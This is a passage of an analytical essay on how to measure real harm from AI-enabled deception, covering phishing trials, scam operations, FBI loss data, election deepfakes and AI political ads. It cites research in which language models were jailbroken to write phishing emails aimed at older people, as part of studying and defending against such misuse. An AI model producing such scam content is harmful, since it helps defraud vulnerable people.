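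The study directly observes the making of the articles, one of the six steps from a model's ability to a loss. It covers distribution only as far as publication on the site and does not measure how many people read the articles. Its evidence on belief comes from a survey of paid participants. It has no data on what readers did next or what harm followed. The yacht story shows that the operation could reach influential people, but not that AI helped it do so.

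Later evidence about similar sites has the same gap. The OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025) describes CopyCop, a Russian network that used versions of Meta's Llama 3 to run more than 300 sites, but that figure measures only the network's output.

### How many people an experiment needs

Field effects are often small, and small effects require very large experiments. Suppose that 50% of people hold a false belief without seeing a fake, and researchers want to detect a rise to 51%. By convention, they accept a 5% chance of finding an effect when there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding the effect if it exists. The standard formula for two equal groups is:

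people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group who hold the belief, 1.96 comes from the 5% limit, and 0.84 from the 80% target. With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.51, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4999 / 0.0001, or about 39,200 people per group.

That assumes everyone in the first group sees the fake, but in a real feed most people will miss any given post. If only a tenth of that group sees the fake, the difference between the groups shrinks from 1 point to 0.1. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so the experiment needs 100 times as many people, or about 3.9 million per group.

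Researchers can solve this by putting a harmless post in the same place in the other group's feeds and comparing only the people who saw either post. Comparing the people who saw the fake with everyone else would not work, because people who use a platform more, or follow different accounts, may have different beliefs to begin with. With the harmless post, researchers would need 39,200 viewers of each post, and so about 392,000 people per group. They would also have to know who saw each post, which usually requires the platform's help.

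Measuring beliefs beforehand also reduces the number of participants needed. If earlier answers correlate at 0.8 with later ones, that number falls by 64%, from 39,200 to about 14,100. However, asking people about a subject may make them more alert to it.

Laboratory experiments need far fewer people because they look for larger effects. For *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), researchers calculated that 1,050 participants would give a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.27 standard deviations, or about 13 percentage points for a belief that half of people hold.

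A field experiment of similar size would probably miss an effect of 1 point. With 1,000 people per group, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.4 points, and the chance of detecting a true 1-point effect is only about 7%. A result of zero would be compatible with a fake that deceived 4% of the people who were meant to see it. Any statistically significant estimate would have to be at least 4.4 points, more than four times the true effect. Small studies can therefore miss real effects or exaggerate them, especially if researchers publish only the striking results.

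The Zurich experiment was too small to show whether personalisation matters. Giving the AI personal information raised its success rate by 1.2 points, but with about 160 posts per group, the margin of error is roughly 8 points. The data are therefore compatible with a large benefit or a moderate disadvantage.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the strong persuasion seen in studies does not carry over to the real world, partly because there is no evidence of it there. If AI were shifting large numbers of people by 10 or 20 points, someone would probably have noticed. But a 1-point effect could go undetected, even though it would mean a million changed minds in a population of 100 million.

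A result near zero is more useful for testing whether a large effect exists. If Kalla's three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and the margin of error on his two-answer question was at most about 4 points. His 1-point result is therefore compatible with no effect or a 5-point effect, but not with the 21-point effect he found for an open conversation.

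## Fraud losses as a record of deception

Fraud is the best-recorded harm from deception because many victims tell the authorities what happened and how much they lost. Their reports provide evidence that experiments cannot, since researchers cannot take people's savings to test whether a fake works. The records are much weaker evidence of how often criminals used AI, and weaker still of how much difference AI made.

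### What a payment shows

Someone who sends money to a nonexistent investment fund has almost certainly believed a false story and acted on it. The amount sent is also a measure of the harm, which surveys, most experiments and counts of online shares cannot provide.

Not every recorded loss comes from deception. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists $20.9 billion in losses from about 1,009,000 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The total includes ransomware, where criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, and extortion, where the victim may pay because the threat is real. The FBI classifies 85% of the losses as "cyber-enabled fraud", but even that category includes extortion.

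### Trials of AI-written phishing

Phishing messages are made to look like they come from a trusted sender so that the recipient will click a link, reveal a password or send money. Researchers can imitate them fairly safely because the link can lead to a harmless page.

In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), a trial with 112 participants, 30% to 44% of recipients clicked a link in emails written by GPT-4. The rate was 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote using an established method of persuasion, and 19% to 28% for generic phishing. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) suggested that AI-written emails had become as effective as those written by people.

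Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) report the final version of that trial in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*. They recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, and told them to expect "targeted marketing emails". One group received an edited version of an old spam email, and 12% clicked. The click rate was 54% both for emails written by human experts and for emails that an AI tool personalised after searching the web for each recipient. It was 56% when people could correct the AI's work.

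With about 25 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between AI and the experts is roughly 28 percentage points, so the tie is weak evidence that they were equally good. The experts' email was also less personalised than the AI's. The AI's progress since 2023 is uncertain too, because the gap closed partly because the click rate for human-written emails fell, and the two trials used different participants and emails.

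For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older people in California who had volunteered for a study about emails. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked a link. The paper describes them as "compromised", but they only opened a page explaining the study. One email offered a free coffee, and someone who clicks on that might never send money to a stranger. No group received human-written emails, so the trial can't show whether AI made the messages more effective.

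*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial closest to ordinary life, which tested four kinds of email on a German university's 7,741 employees during compulsory security training.

| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, human-written | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, AI-written | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
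| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a human expert | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The paper gives 10.0% for the emails personalised by AI, because it divides by the number sent rather than the number delivered.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate. However, the personalised emails went only to employees with public information online, while most of the generic ones went to employees without any, some of whom may have had inactive accounts. Among employees with public information, about 7% clicked the generic AI-written email and 5% the generic human-written one, so personalisation raised the click rate in this group by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2. This estimate is imprecise because only about 300 of these employees were sent each generic email.

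The human expert had the same information as the AI and got more than twice its click rate. But the expert took nearly 12 hours to produce 100 emails, which led to 24 clicks. The AI's emails led to 330 clicks at a cost of roughly $120, and the expert would have needed about 160 hours to get that many. AI's advantage here was volume. The researchers used small models that could run on a single graphics processor, so a stronger model might also have written better emails.

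The university had warned its staff about the training a week before the emails began, which probably made them more careful. Click rates also vary widely between workplaces. Czybik and colleagues report that some exceeded 30% in the simulations that Weinz, Zannone and colleagues ran at three organisations for *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats* (2025). A click rate from one workplace is therefore a poor guide to another, and comparisons within a trial are more useful. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) made such a comparison at another university and, according to Czybik and colleagues, found that AI-written emails could match human-written ones.

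Some studies rely on stated intentions, which are weaker evidence than clicks. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) varied the amount of workplace detail in AI-written phishing and asked people whether they would open the link, but notes that this is not the same as observing clicks.

### A week of messages from a stranger

Many of the largest frauds depend on weeks of conversation. In a romance-baiting scam, someone befriends or courts the victim online and then steers them towards a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines how such operations work and whether AI could take over the work of building trust.

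In the experiment, 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners for a week. They believed both were people, but one was an AI. On the last day, each partner suggested installing a harmless app, to imitate the moment when a scammer suggests an investment platform. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people), and the human persuaded 18% (about four). Participants also trusted the AI more.

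The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and took part as one of their work duties, so they had less practice than real scammers. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle app, and some participants may have preferred the productivity app. The result is reasonable evidence that an AI can pose as a person for a week and win enough trust to get a small favour, but it doesn't show that the AI could have persuaded anyone to hand over their savings.

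Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, most of them trafficking survivors forced to take part. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they had used AI in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. No interviewee described an operation that had fully automated building trust with victims, partly because forced labour was still cheaper. Senior staff took over the conversation when it was time to take the money.

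The researchers found these workers through charities, survivor networks and other contacts, so the sample may not be typical. But the workers' accounts suggest that many scams now use AI without depending on it.

### From a message to a payment

A phishing email causes a loss only if it gets past the spam filter, the recipient clicks and then pays or gives something away, and the bank lets the money go. In simplified form:

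losses = messages delivered × share who click × share of clickers who pay × average payment

Most trials measure only the click rate, and a higher click rate does not necessarily mean higher losses. Suppose criminals send 10,000 personalised emails and 10,000 generic ones. If 10% of people click the personalised email and 1% of those pay, the criminals receive ten payments. They also receive ten if 5% click the generic email and 2% of those pay. People who click the generic email could be more likely to pay if a clumsy message attracts only the most trusting recipients. Gressel and colleagues report that scammers drop people who keep expressing doubts, because they are unlikely to pay.

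The trials also leave out some defences. The German university let the researchers' emails bypass its spam filter, though in a test the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails. AI may help defenders more. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, recognised about 97% of phishing emails without wrongly flagging any of the 18 genuine ones. With so few genuine emails, the actual false-alarm rate could have been as high as about 15%.

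A record of fraud losses does not include people who were deceived into agreeing to pay but whose bank stopped the payment. One of the older volunteers who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's trial, a retired physician aged 85, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

The FBI's figures show that a type of fraud can produce many complaints but relatively small losses. Phishing and spoofing (faking a sender's identity) produced the most complaints in 2025, 191,561, but losses of only $216 million, or about $1,100 per complaint. Business email compromise, in which criminals hijack or imitate business communications to redirect payments, produced 24,768 complaints and losses of $3.0 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. The FBI assigns each complaint to one crime type, so a phishing email that led to a large transfer may count as business email compromise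 rather than phishing.

### How the FBI identifies AI

The FBI marks a complaint as "AI related" if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". In 2025 it gave this label to 22,364 complaints with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the total.

| Crime type | All losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649m | $632m | 7.3% |
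| Business email compromise | $3,047m | $30m | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135m | $19m | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | $929m | $19m | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798m | $7m | 0.9% |
| Phishing and spoofing | $216m | $10m | 4.8% |

The label can include frauds in which AI deceived nobody. A victim who invested in a fake "AI trading" scheme would mention AI in the complaint even if people had written every message and made the website by hand. This may partly explain why investment fraud has the highest share.

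The label also misses frauds in which criminals used AI without the victim noticing. Victims usually discover the fraud because their money is gone, but they may never learn whether a person or a language model wrote the messages. The FBI says that criminals based in South-East Asia, using trafficked workers, commit most cryptocurrency investment fraud. If the 34 workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed are typical of these operations, AI plays some part in far more than 7% of investment losses.

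The FBI seems to agree, arguing that the gap between the $632 million in AI-related losses and the total for investment fraud shows that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. This is plausible, but the gap alone doesn't support it, because the gap would also be large if most of these scams used no AI.

The AI-related complaints listed by crime type add up to only 13,496, with losses of $799 million. Every complaint should have exactly one type, so 8,868 complaints and about $95 million in losses are unaccounted for. The data also can't establish a trend, because the FBI did not record the AI-related label in 2023 or 2024, according to its comparison tables for older victims.

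Many victims never report a fraud. The FBI says that shame and fear often stop victims of sexual extortion from asking for help, and victims of romance scams may feel similar shame. The FBI also says that some organisations report a ransomware attack without stating a loss. Under-reporting makes total losses look too small, but it changes the AI-related share only if victims of AI scams report at a different rate from other victims.

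### Growth from other causes

Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, almost entirely before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They then doubled to $20.9 billion by 2025. Reported losses therefore grew at a faster annual percentage rate in the two years before AI chatbots became popular than in the three years after.

Complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion of the 2025 losses, nearly 13 times the AI-related figure, though the two categories overlap. Even if all the AI-related losses were new in 2025, they would account for only about a fifth of the $4.3 billion increase in total losses from 2024 to 2025.

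Data from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, also show growth that started before the AI boom. Heiding and Lermen cite FTC figures showing that older people's reports of impersonation scams with large losses more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2024. The figures do not separate scams that used AI from those that did not.

Companies that sell protection against fraud sometimes make AI's contribution look larger than the evidence supports. Adaptive Security, for example, states that AI-written phishing gets a 54% click rate, compared with 12% for "traditional campaigns". Both figures come from the 101-person trial, but the company leaves out the human experts, who also got 54%. The 12% was for old spam, so the comparison shows an advantage of good phishing over old spam rather than of AI over people.

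Industry estimates also appear in research. Ho and colleagues cite a 40-fold rise in fraud incidents involving deepfakes between 2022 and 2024, and a projection that AI-assisted fraud will cost Americans $40 billion a year by 2027. The 40-fold figure means little without the number of cases, since a rise from 5 cases to 200 would also be 40-fold. The $40 billion projection is about twice the losses from all internet crime reported to the FBI in 2025 and 45 times the losses in AI-related complaints. Unreported losses could account for some of the difference, but for the projection to be right, AI-assisted fraud would still have to be far larger than the official records suggest, or grow extremely fast.

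### The $25 million video call

*Experts disagree on how to fight AI disinformation* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports that a finance worker in Hong Kong transferred $25 million in 2024 after criminals deceived them with a deepfake video call. The case shows that a fake video call can persuade an employee to send a very large sum of company money.

The $25 million theft does not show how often such calls succeed. Nobody has counted the attempts, so criminals might have tried the same thing on two companies or on twenty thousand. The known cases are also unrepresentative, because the press reports a theft that large but usually not a call that a suspicious employee hangs up on. The failed impersonation of a Ferrari executive did become public, but one known success and one known failure are too few to estimate a success rate.

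The case also can't show that the deepfake was necessary. The same worker might have paid after a convincing email or an ordinary phone call. According to the FBI's 2025 figures, criminals took $3.0 billion through business email compromise, and only 1% of that came from complaints that mentioned AI.

A single theft of this size can distort annual statistics by causing a sharp rise from one year to the next. Losses reported in AI-related complaints about business email compromise totalled $30 million in 2025, so one more case like Hong Kong's would have increased the figure by more than 80%.

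Voice cloning has also caused more alarm than the recorded losses would explain. Loth and colleagues surveyed 54 experts on AI disinformation, who rated fake audio as the greatest threat in finance, though its lead over video and text could easily be due to chance. In its section on AI, the FBI reports just over $5 million in losses from "distress" scams, in which a caller may use a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble. The experts may be overestimating the threat, but the FBI's figure may also be too low. Listeners often mistake a cloned voice for the real speaker, so some victims may have reported an impostor without suspecting a clone.

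### How to isolate AI's contribution

Investigators could start by checking the FBI's label against a random sample of case files, including complaints that don't mention AI. Suppose they found that criminals had used AI in 60% of the labelled investment complaints and 20% of the others. With 4,356 labelled complaints and 68,628 others, about 16,300 cases would involve AI, or 22% of the total. More than four-fifths of those cases would lack the label.

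Such an audit would be difficult, because investigators can rarely tell who or what wrote a message, and victims seldom record phone calls. Seized computers would be better evidence, as would AI developers' records of what scammers asked their models to produce. Investigators would also need to note what the AI did, because translating a greeting and imitating a daughter's voice both count as using AI but probably don't contribute equally to a loss.

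Even a perfect audit would measure only how often criminals used AI, not how much they would have stolen without it. To estimate the harm AI adds, researchers need to compare similar scams with and without it.

One option is to use the fact that AI helps some scammers more than others. The workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed said that AI let them approach victims in languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. If AI adds to losses, they should have risen faster among speakers of languages that scammers previously could not write well:

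AI's effect ≈ growth in losses in newly accessible languages − growth in losses in languages scammers already used

If losses grew by 80% in the first group and 50% in the second, AI would account for about 30 percentage points of the growth in the first. This estimate assumes that losses in both groups would have grown at the same rate without AI, which researchers could check by comparing their growth in the years before chatbots. The estimate would also leave out any benefit that scammers got from AI in languages they already wrote well.

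When an AI developer blocks a scam operation's accounts, researchers could also track payments to bank accounts or cryptocurrency wallets linked to it and compare them with payments to similar operations that kept their access. A lasting fall would suggest that AI had been increasing losses. If payments barely changed, AI might have made little difference, or the scammers might have switched to another model within days.

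Bank data could help with both comparisons, because banks can see payments they block and payments that customers never report to the police. Banks don't know what persuaded the customer, but they could ask a random sample of people with blocked or disputed payments how the scammer first made contact, whether there was a voice or video call, and who the caller claimed to be. The survey would also include people like the retired physician, who were deceived but lost nothing.

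## What elections reveal about AI-generated political media

Deception is harder to measure in elections than in fraud, because victims of fraud can say what they lost and to whom, while a secret ballot doesn't show why the voter cast it. Elections are still worth examining because many people predicted that AI would disrupt them. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world, and said AI was making the problem worse. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) collects other warnings about the elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half the world's population could vote, including one of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". Such predictions are hard to score because the people making them rarely specified how many votes AI would change or how anyone would know.

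### Counting incidents after 2024

The magazine WIRED collected known uses of AI in political content during the 2024 elections worldwide. Computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan classified all 78 cases in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* and found no deceptive intent in 39. For example, a candidate in California who had lost his voice openly used a clone of it to speak to voters. Four of the other 39 were financial scams, which leaves 35 attempts to deceive people about politics.

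For each deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what it would have cost to make something similar without AI, for instance by hiring an actor or a video editor. The estimates never exceeded a few hundred dollars, though some forgers might not have gone to the trouble. They also cite the News Literacy Project, an American charity that documented misinformation about the 2024 US election and found "cheap fakes", made without AI, seven times as often as AI-generated content. In India, someone made a cheap fake just by cutting the word "not" from a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict victory for Narendra Modi.

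Fears of a flood of AI fakes were clearly exaggerated, at least judging by the fakes that people found. But in a list of incidents, a video with ten viewers counts as much as one with ten million, and fakes that no journalist noticed are missing. The German Marshall Fund's list for the same elections has 133 entries, partly because it starts earlier. WIRED's list also included a video that used a hired actor and no AI.

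### Two recordings

In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's presidential primary. The US Federal Communications Commission fined the perpetrator $6 million, but nobody measured how many recipients believed the message or stayed home because of it.

Campaigns often send recorded messages, so to be deceived by the call, recipients only had to believe that Biden had recorded it. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the call had much effect, but they wrongly assume that recipients would have to believe the president was personally telephoning them.

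Turnout figures also can't settle whether the call kept people from voting. Biden's name was not on the ballot and his supporters had to write it in, so no earlier primary offers a fair comparison. Suppose the call reached 10,000 people and deceived 5% of them into staying home. Those 500 lost votes would equal about 0.4% of the roughly 120,000 Democratic ballots, a drop that bad weather could easily hide.

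The other well-known case comes from Slovakia, where a recording spread two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023. In it, Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote. Both said the recording was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation. Slovakia restricts campaigning just before a vote, which made it harder to respond. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* lists last-minute fakes that are hard to debunk among the ways AI can damage elections even on a small scale.

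Šimečka's party, Progressive Slovakia, came second, with about 18% of the vote against 23% for Robert Fico's party. The idea that the recording made him lose is based on its having come out shortly before the vote. Exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia narrowly ahead, but the gap between those polls and the result is not evidence of the recording's effect. Exit pollsters ask people how they have just voted, so anyone the recording had put off would have reported voting for someone else. For the recording to have reduced the party's share by five points by driving supporters away, more than a fifth of them would have had to leave within two days. A smaller effect is quite possible, but the result doesn't show whether there was one.

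### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

In 2024, American campaigns hardly used AI in their own advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political ads, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in that election cycle. Its first count for the 2026 midterms was $19.7 million (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026), and its September update put the total at $80 million or more (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). Its October count, which runs to 11 October, was at least $137 million (Greenwood, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026; Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026).

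| Count published | AI ads found | Spending on them | Republican share of spending | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | $19.7m | Not given here | Not given here |
| September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80m | 83% | 31% |
| October 2026 | 220 | $137m | 88% | 27% |

Political campaigns' reported spending to promote AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms had reached $187 million by 12 November (Deck, 2026).

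Wesleyan's researchers find the ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and looking for signs of AI in the ads they already track. They take the spending figures from estimates by AdImpact, an advertising data company. They say their count is too low, since an ad can use AI without anyone being able to tell. The Texas Tribune (2026) examined an ad from the Texas primaries with detection tools, which can make errors, and looked for clues such as blurred signs and an oddly folded flag.

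The 27% disclosure rate is probably too high for the same reason. Ads with disclaimers are easy to find, while those without them are counted only if a reporter or researcher notices them. Federal law does not require disclaimers. More than 30 states had some law on AI in political ads by June 2026, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, a guide from the law firm Wiley, but the rules vary by state.

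Some of the growth between May and September may come from a wider search. In May the researchers described watching for deepfakes, which are videos faked to show someone doing or saying something, and in September they described watching for other AI visuals as well. This change could hardly explain the full rise from under $50,000 to $137 million.

The sums are also small compared with other campaign spending. The $19.7 million counted in May was equivalent to about 1% of the nearly $2 billion that advertisers had spent on congressional and gubernatorial races by then. In the Texas Senate race alone, advertisers spent more than $112 million between 8 and 27 September, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026).

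Spending is a closer measure of exposure than the number of ads because it shows how much distribution a campaign bought. But it leaves out ads that spread for free. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate in Texas, spent almost nothing on ads in those weeks of September, yet one of his best-known AI ads was available to anyone on X.

### Ads that mock and ads that could pass as real

Paxton's Democratic opponent, James Talarico, was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms. Three of the ads against him show the range of media that people call "deepfakes."

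| Sponsor | What viewers saw | Signs that it was artificial |
|---|---|---|
| National Republican Senatorial Committee | A realistic Talarico speaking to the camera in front of a Texas flag | The words "AI GENERATED" |
| Citizens for Sanity, a Republican political action committee | Talarico in a dress, singing a 15-second parody song | The whole scene |
| Paxton's campaign | Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving an invented speech about God and gender | The crayon |

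The first ad was the most likely to pass as real. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes it as showing Talarico seeming to say that "radicalised white men are the greatest domestic terrorist threat in our country", and then to add "So true". The script drew on his real old posts. A viewer who missed the label would wrongly believe that he had filmed the video, but could be right that he once expressed the opinion. He apparently never made the approving remarks between the posts, so a viewer could also be misled about how he feels about those posts now.

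Since 2019, it has been a crime in Texas to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election with intent to deceive voters and hurt a candidate. The November election was still months away when the ad appeared, as the California television station KEYT pointed out. A visible label would also make it harder to prove intent to deceive.

*AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that the Talarico parody was part of a six-figure campaign. Few viewers can have thought that he really sang it. The ad could still hurt him, as earlier political deepfakes hurt politicians even though viewers did not believe the videos. But if the parody lost him votes by making him look ridiculous, it worked in the same way as an unkind cartoon.

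Other ads are harder to classify. *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Midterm Ads* (Walker, 2026) describes one in which Kathy Hochul, the governor of New York, walks beside the mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and reminds him, "don't say affordable". The conversation never happened, and the ad had no disclaimer. Some viewers would take it as a sketch about two politicians, but others might mistake it for leaked footage.

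Wesleyan's 220 ads include all of these types, as well as ads that only used AI to replace stock footage, such as a handshake. Suppose 90 of the ads used AI for backgrounds, 70 were obvious mockery and 60 showed a real person in a believable invented scene. The total of 220 would then be almost four times the number of ads that could deceive anyone about what a candidate said or did. The published totals do not separate the types, so the real split could be quite different.

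Even a single post can be difficult to classify. In August 2024, Donald Trump shared pictures that suggested Taylor Swift and her fans supported him. Kapoor and Narayanan found that two of the pictures showed a real fan, others were AI-generated and came from a post labeled "satire", and one showed a fabricated endorsement that might not have been made with AI. An incident list records all of this as one case of AI use. People often share satire for fun, but Trump used the satirical pictures as a sign of support.

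Coders could separate the types by recording whether an ad shows a real person doing something they never did, then asking a sample of viewers what they thought had happened, without mentioning AI. The classification would not depend on the sponsor's intention, because a joke that some viewers take literally can deceive more people than a serious fake.

### Why winning or losing does not measure an ad

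Talarico won, and Javaid (2026) reported for NPR on the ads' performance after the election in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. The story's summary cites Republican strategists, who said that campaigns were still learning to use AI after heavy losses. The summary mentions neither an experiment nor a poll, so the headline's claim that the ads didn't sway voters is best treated as professional opinion. Strategists have seen their own polling, but they also have reasons to blame a defeat on something they can fix next time.

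To measure an ad's effect, researchers would need the candidate's vote share with and without the ad, and an election provides only the first number. Suppose a candidate wins 51% of the vote after his opponents run an AI ad against him. If he would have won 53% without it, the ad lowered his share by two points but didn't defeat him. If he would have won 49%, the ad backfired and won him the seat. Polls taken before the ad are a poor substitute for the missing number because they are often off by several points and everything else in the campaign changes too. In Texas, one AI ad competed with more than $100 million of other advertising in under three weeks.

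Comparing many races would not isolate the effect of AI ads. Republicans paid for 81% of the AI ads that Wesleyan had found by October, in a year when Republicans did badly. Candidates attacked with AI would therefore have tended to win even if every ad had reduced their vote. In a good year for Republicans, the same comparison would make the ads look effective even if they had no effect. Sponsors also choose where to advertise and may spend most in races that are already close.

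AI-generated political ads may backfire, although voters who dislike an attack ad can still remember the attack. In a survey that Greenwood describes, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. PolitiFact cites a November 2025 study in which campaigns were wary of generative AI because they expected a bad reaction from the press and public, though it adds that this attitude seems to be changing. Greenwood (2026) also reports, in *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds*, that consumers were more likely to prefer ads made by people.

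### The case that the effects are small

Simon and Altay give a better reason than election results to think that AI changes few votes. They argue that voters are hard to persuade, which political scientists knew before generative AI. Most people come to an election with a party loyalty and years of experience, and a new message has to compete with both.

The evidence comes largely from field experiments on ordinary campaigning. In 2017, Kalla and Broockman combined 40 of these experiments and estimated that contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose in American general elections. Their nine new experiments gave the same average. In a later study, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, and the ads had only small effects on turnout. Other researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook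 and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and detected no effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates or political knowledge.

Simon and Altay also argue that attention is scarce. A model can write a million posts, but people have no more time to read than before. The 2024 election cycle in the United States already cost more than $15 billion, so a new fake has to compete with an enormous amount of other material.

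People also seek out political content that fits what they already think. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that, given this demand, a more convincing fake adds little, because someone who despises a politician will accept a crude one and supporters will reject even a good one. If they are right, AI mostly increases the supply of falsehoods to people who already had plenty of them.

The ad experiments are strong evidence about the average ad in a well-known race but weaker evidence about deception, because most ads repeat familiar attacks, while a fake can tell voters something new, such as an invented confession or a wrong polling date. Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero also applies to general elections, whereas the New Hampshire call targeted a primary, where voters can't rely on party to choose a candidate. The chatbot experiments fit this pattern, with larger effects on a little-known ballot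 measure than on opinions of Trump and Harris.

### What the sceptics' evidence could miss

An effect can be too small for any election study to detect and still decide an election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. About 270 people switching sides would have reversed that result, but detecting even a one-point effect takes tens of thousands of participants. A fake about a school board candidate or a single polling station could also matter locally without showing up in national figures. These examples do not show that such effects are common, only that the lack of a visible effect on an election is weak evidence against them.

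AI-generated media could also harm trust, which vote counts do not measure. During the 2024 campaign, a claim went viral that photographs of a large crowd waiting for Kamala Harris were fake, because the crowd did not appear in the reflection on her plane. The Atlantic Council (2024) explains that the crowd was real, thousands of people had seen it, and the plane was angled away from it. No deepfake was involved. Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis of more than 194,000 people in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. They treat this scepticism as a reason why persuasion is difficult, but liars also exploit it when they dismiss real evidence.

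Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, warned in an interview with Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to decide they can't know what to believe, and so believe nothing. That effect might build up over several elections, which a six-week experiment would not detect. Simon and Altay reply that the eight-month ad study found little effect even after hundreds of ads, and that repetition does not help a source people distrust. Their reply is stronger on votes than on trust because the study tested whether ads could change voting, not whether years of fakes make people doubt real footage.

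The incident counts from 2024 also predate the realistic video generators that campaigns could use in 2026. Better video does not weaken Simon and Altay's points about loyal voters and limited attention, since neither depends on how good the fakes are. Paid advertising, which campaigns have always used to reach people, is a bigger challenge to their argument. The typical worry in 2024 was an anonymous forger with no audience, but in 2026 parties and candidates paid to show AI-generated scenes on television, where undecided voters would see them. It is still unknown whether AI made those ads any more effective than ordinary ones.

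A campaign could test the effect of an AI-generated ad fairly cheaply. The ad with the realistic Talarico would suit this test because its script came largely from his real posts. Streaming services let advertisers choose which households see an ad, so a sponsor could randomly assign households to see the AI version, a version with the same posts as on-screen text, or an unrelated ad. Researchers would then ask all three groups about their vote and whether Talarico had recorded the video. Comparing the first two groups would show what the AI added, and the question about the recording would show how many people it deceived.

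## How well laboratory effects predict effects in the field

Laboratory experiments predict the size of effects in ordinary life poorly. The same kind of message often has a much smaller effect there, sometimes a tenth as large, and the gap varies too much between subjects for a standard correction to work. Experiments are better at showing that an effect exists, and sometimes at showing which of two messages is stronger. Part of the gap arises because people in an experiment are already paying attention, while many people who scroll past a fake never pay attention to it.

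### From a laboratory effect to a number of people

A formula can fill in the steps that an experiment skips:

people changed = people reached × share who pay attention × laboratory effect × share of the effect that persists − people changed in the counterfactual

Suppose an AI-generated video reaches 1,000,000 people and 30% of them pay attention. In the laboratory, the video raised the share of people who believed its false claim by 5 percentage points, and a third of that effect lasts a month. The video would then leave 1,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.05 × 1/3 = 5,000 people with a false belief a month later. Applying the full laboratory effect to everyone reached would give 50,000. If the forger would otherwise have posted an edited photograph that misled 4,000 people for as long, using AI added only 1,000.

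If 3% of people pay attention instead of 30%, the 5,000 becomes 500. In a fraud that takes the money within hours, persistence hardly matters, and the figure is 15,000 instead of 5,000. Errors in the estimates also multiply, so if the true values for attention, effect and persistence could each be half or double the estimates, the answer could be from 625 to 40,000. The number of people reached is often uncertain too, because prevalence figures rarely measure exposure.

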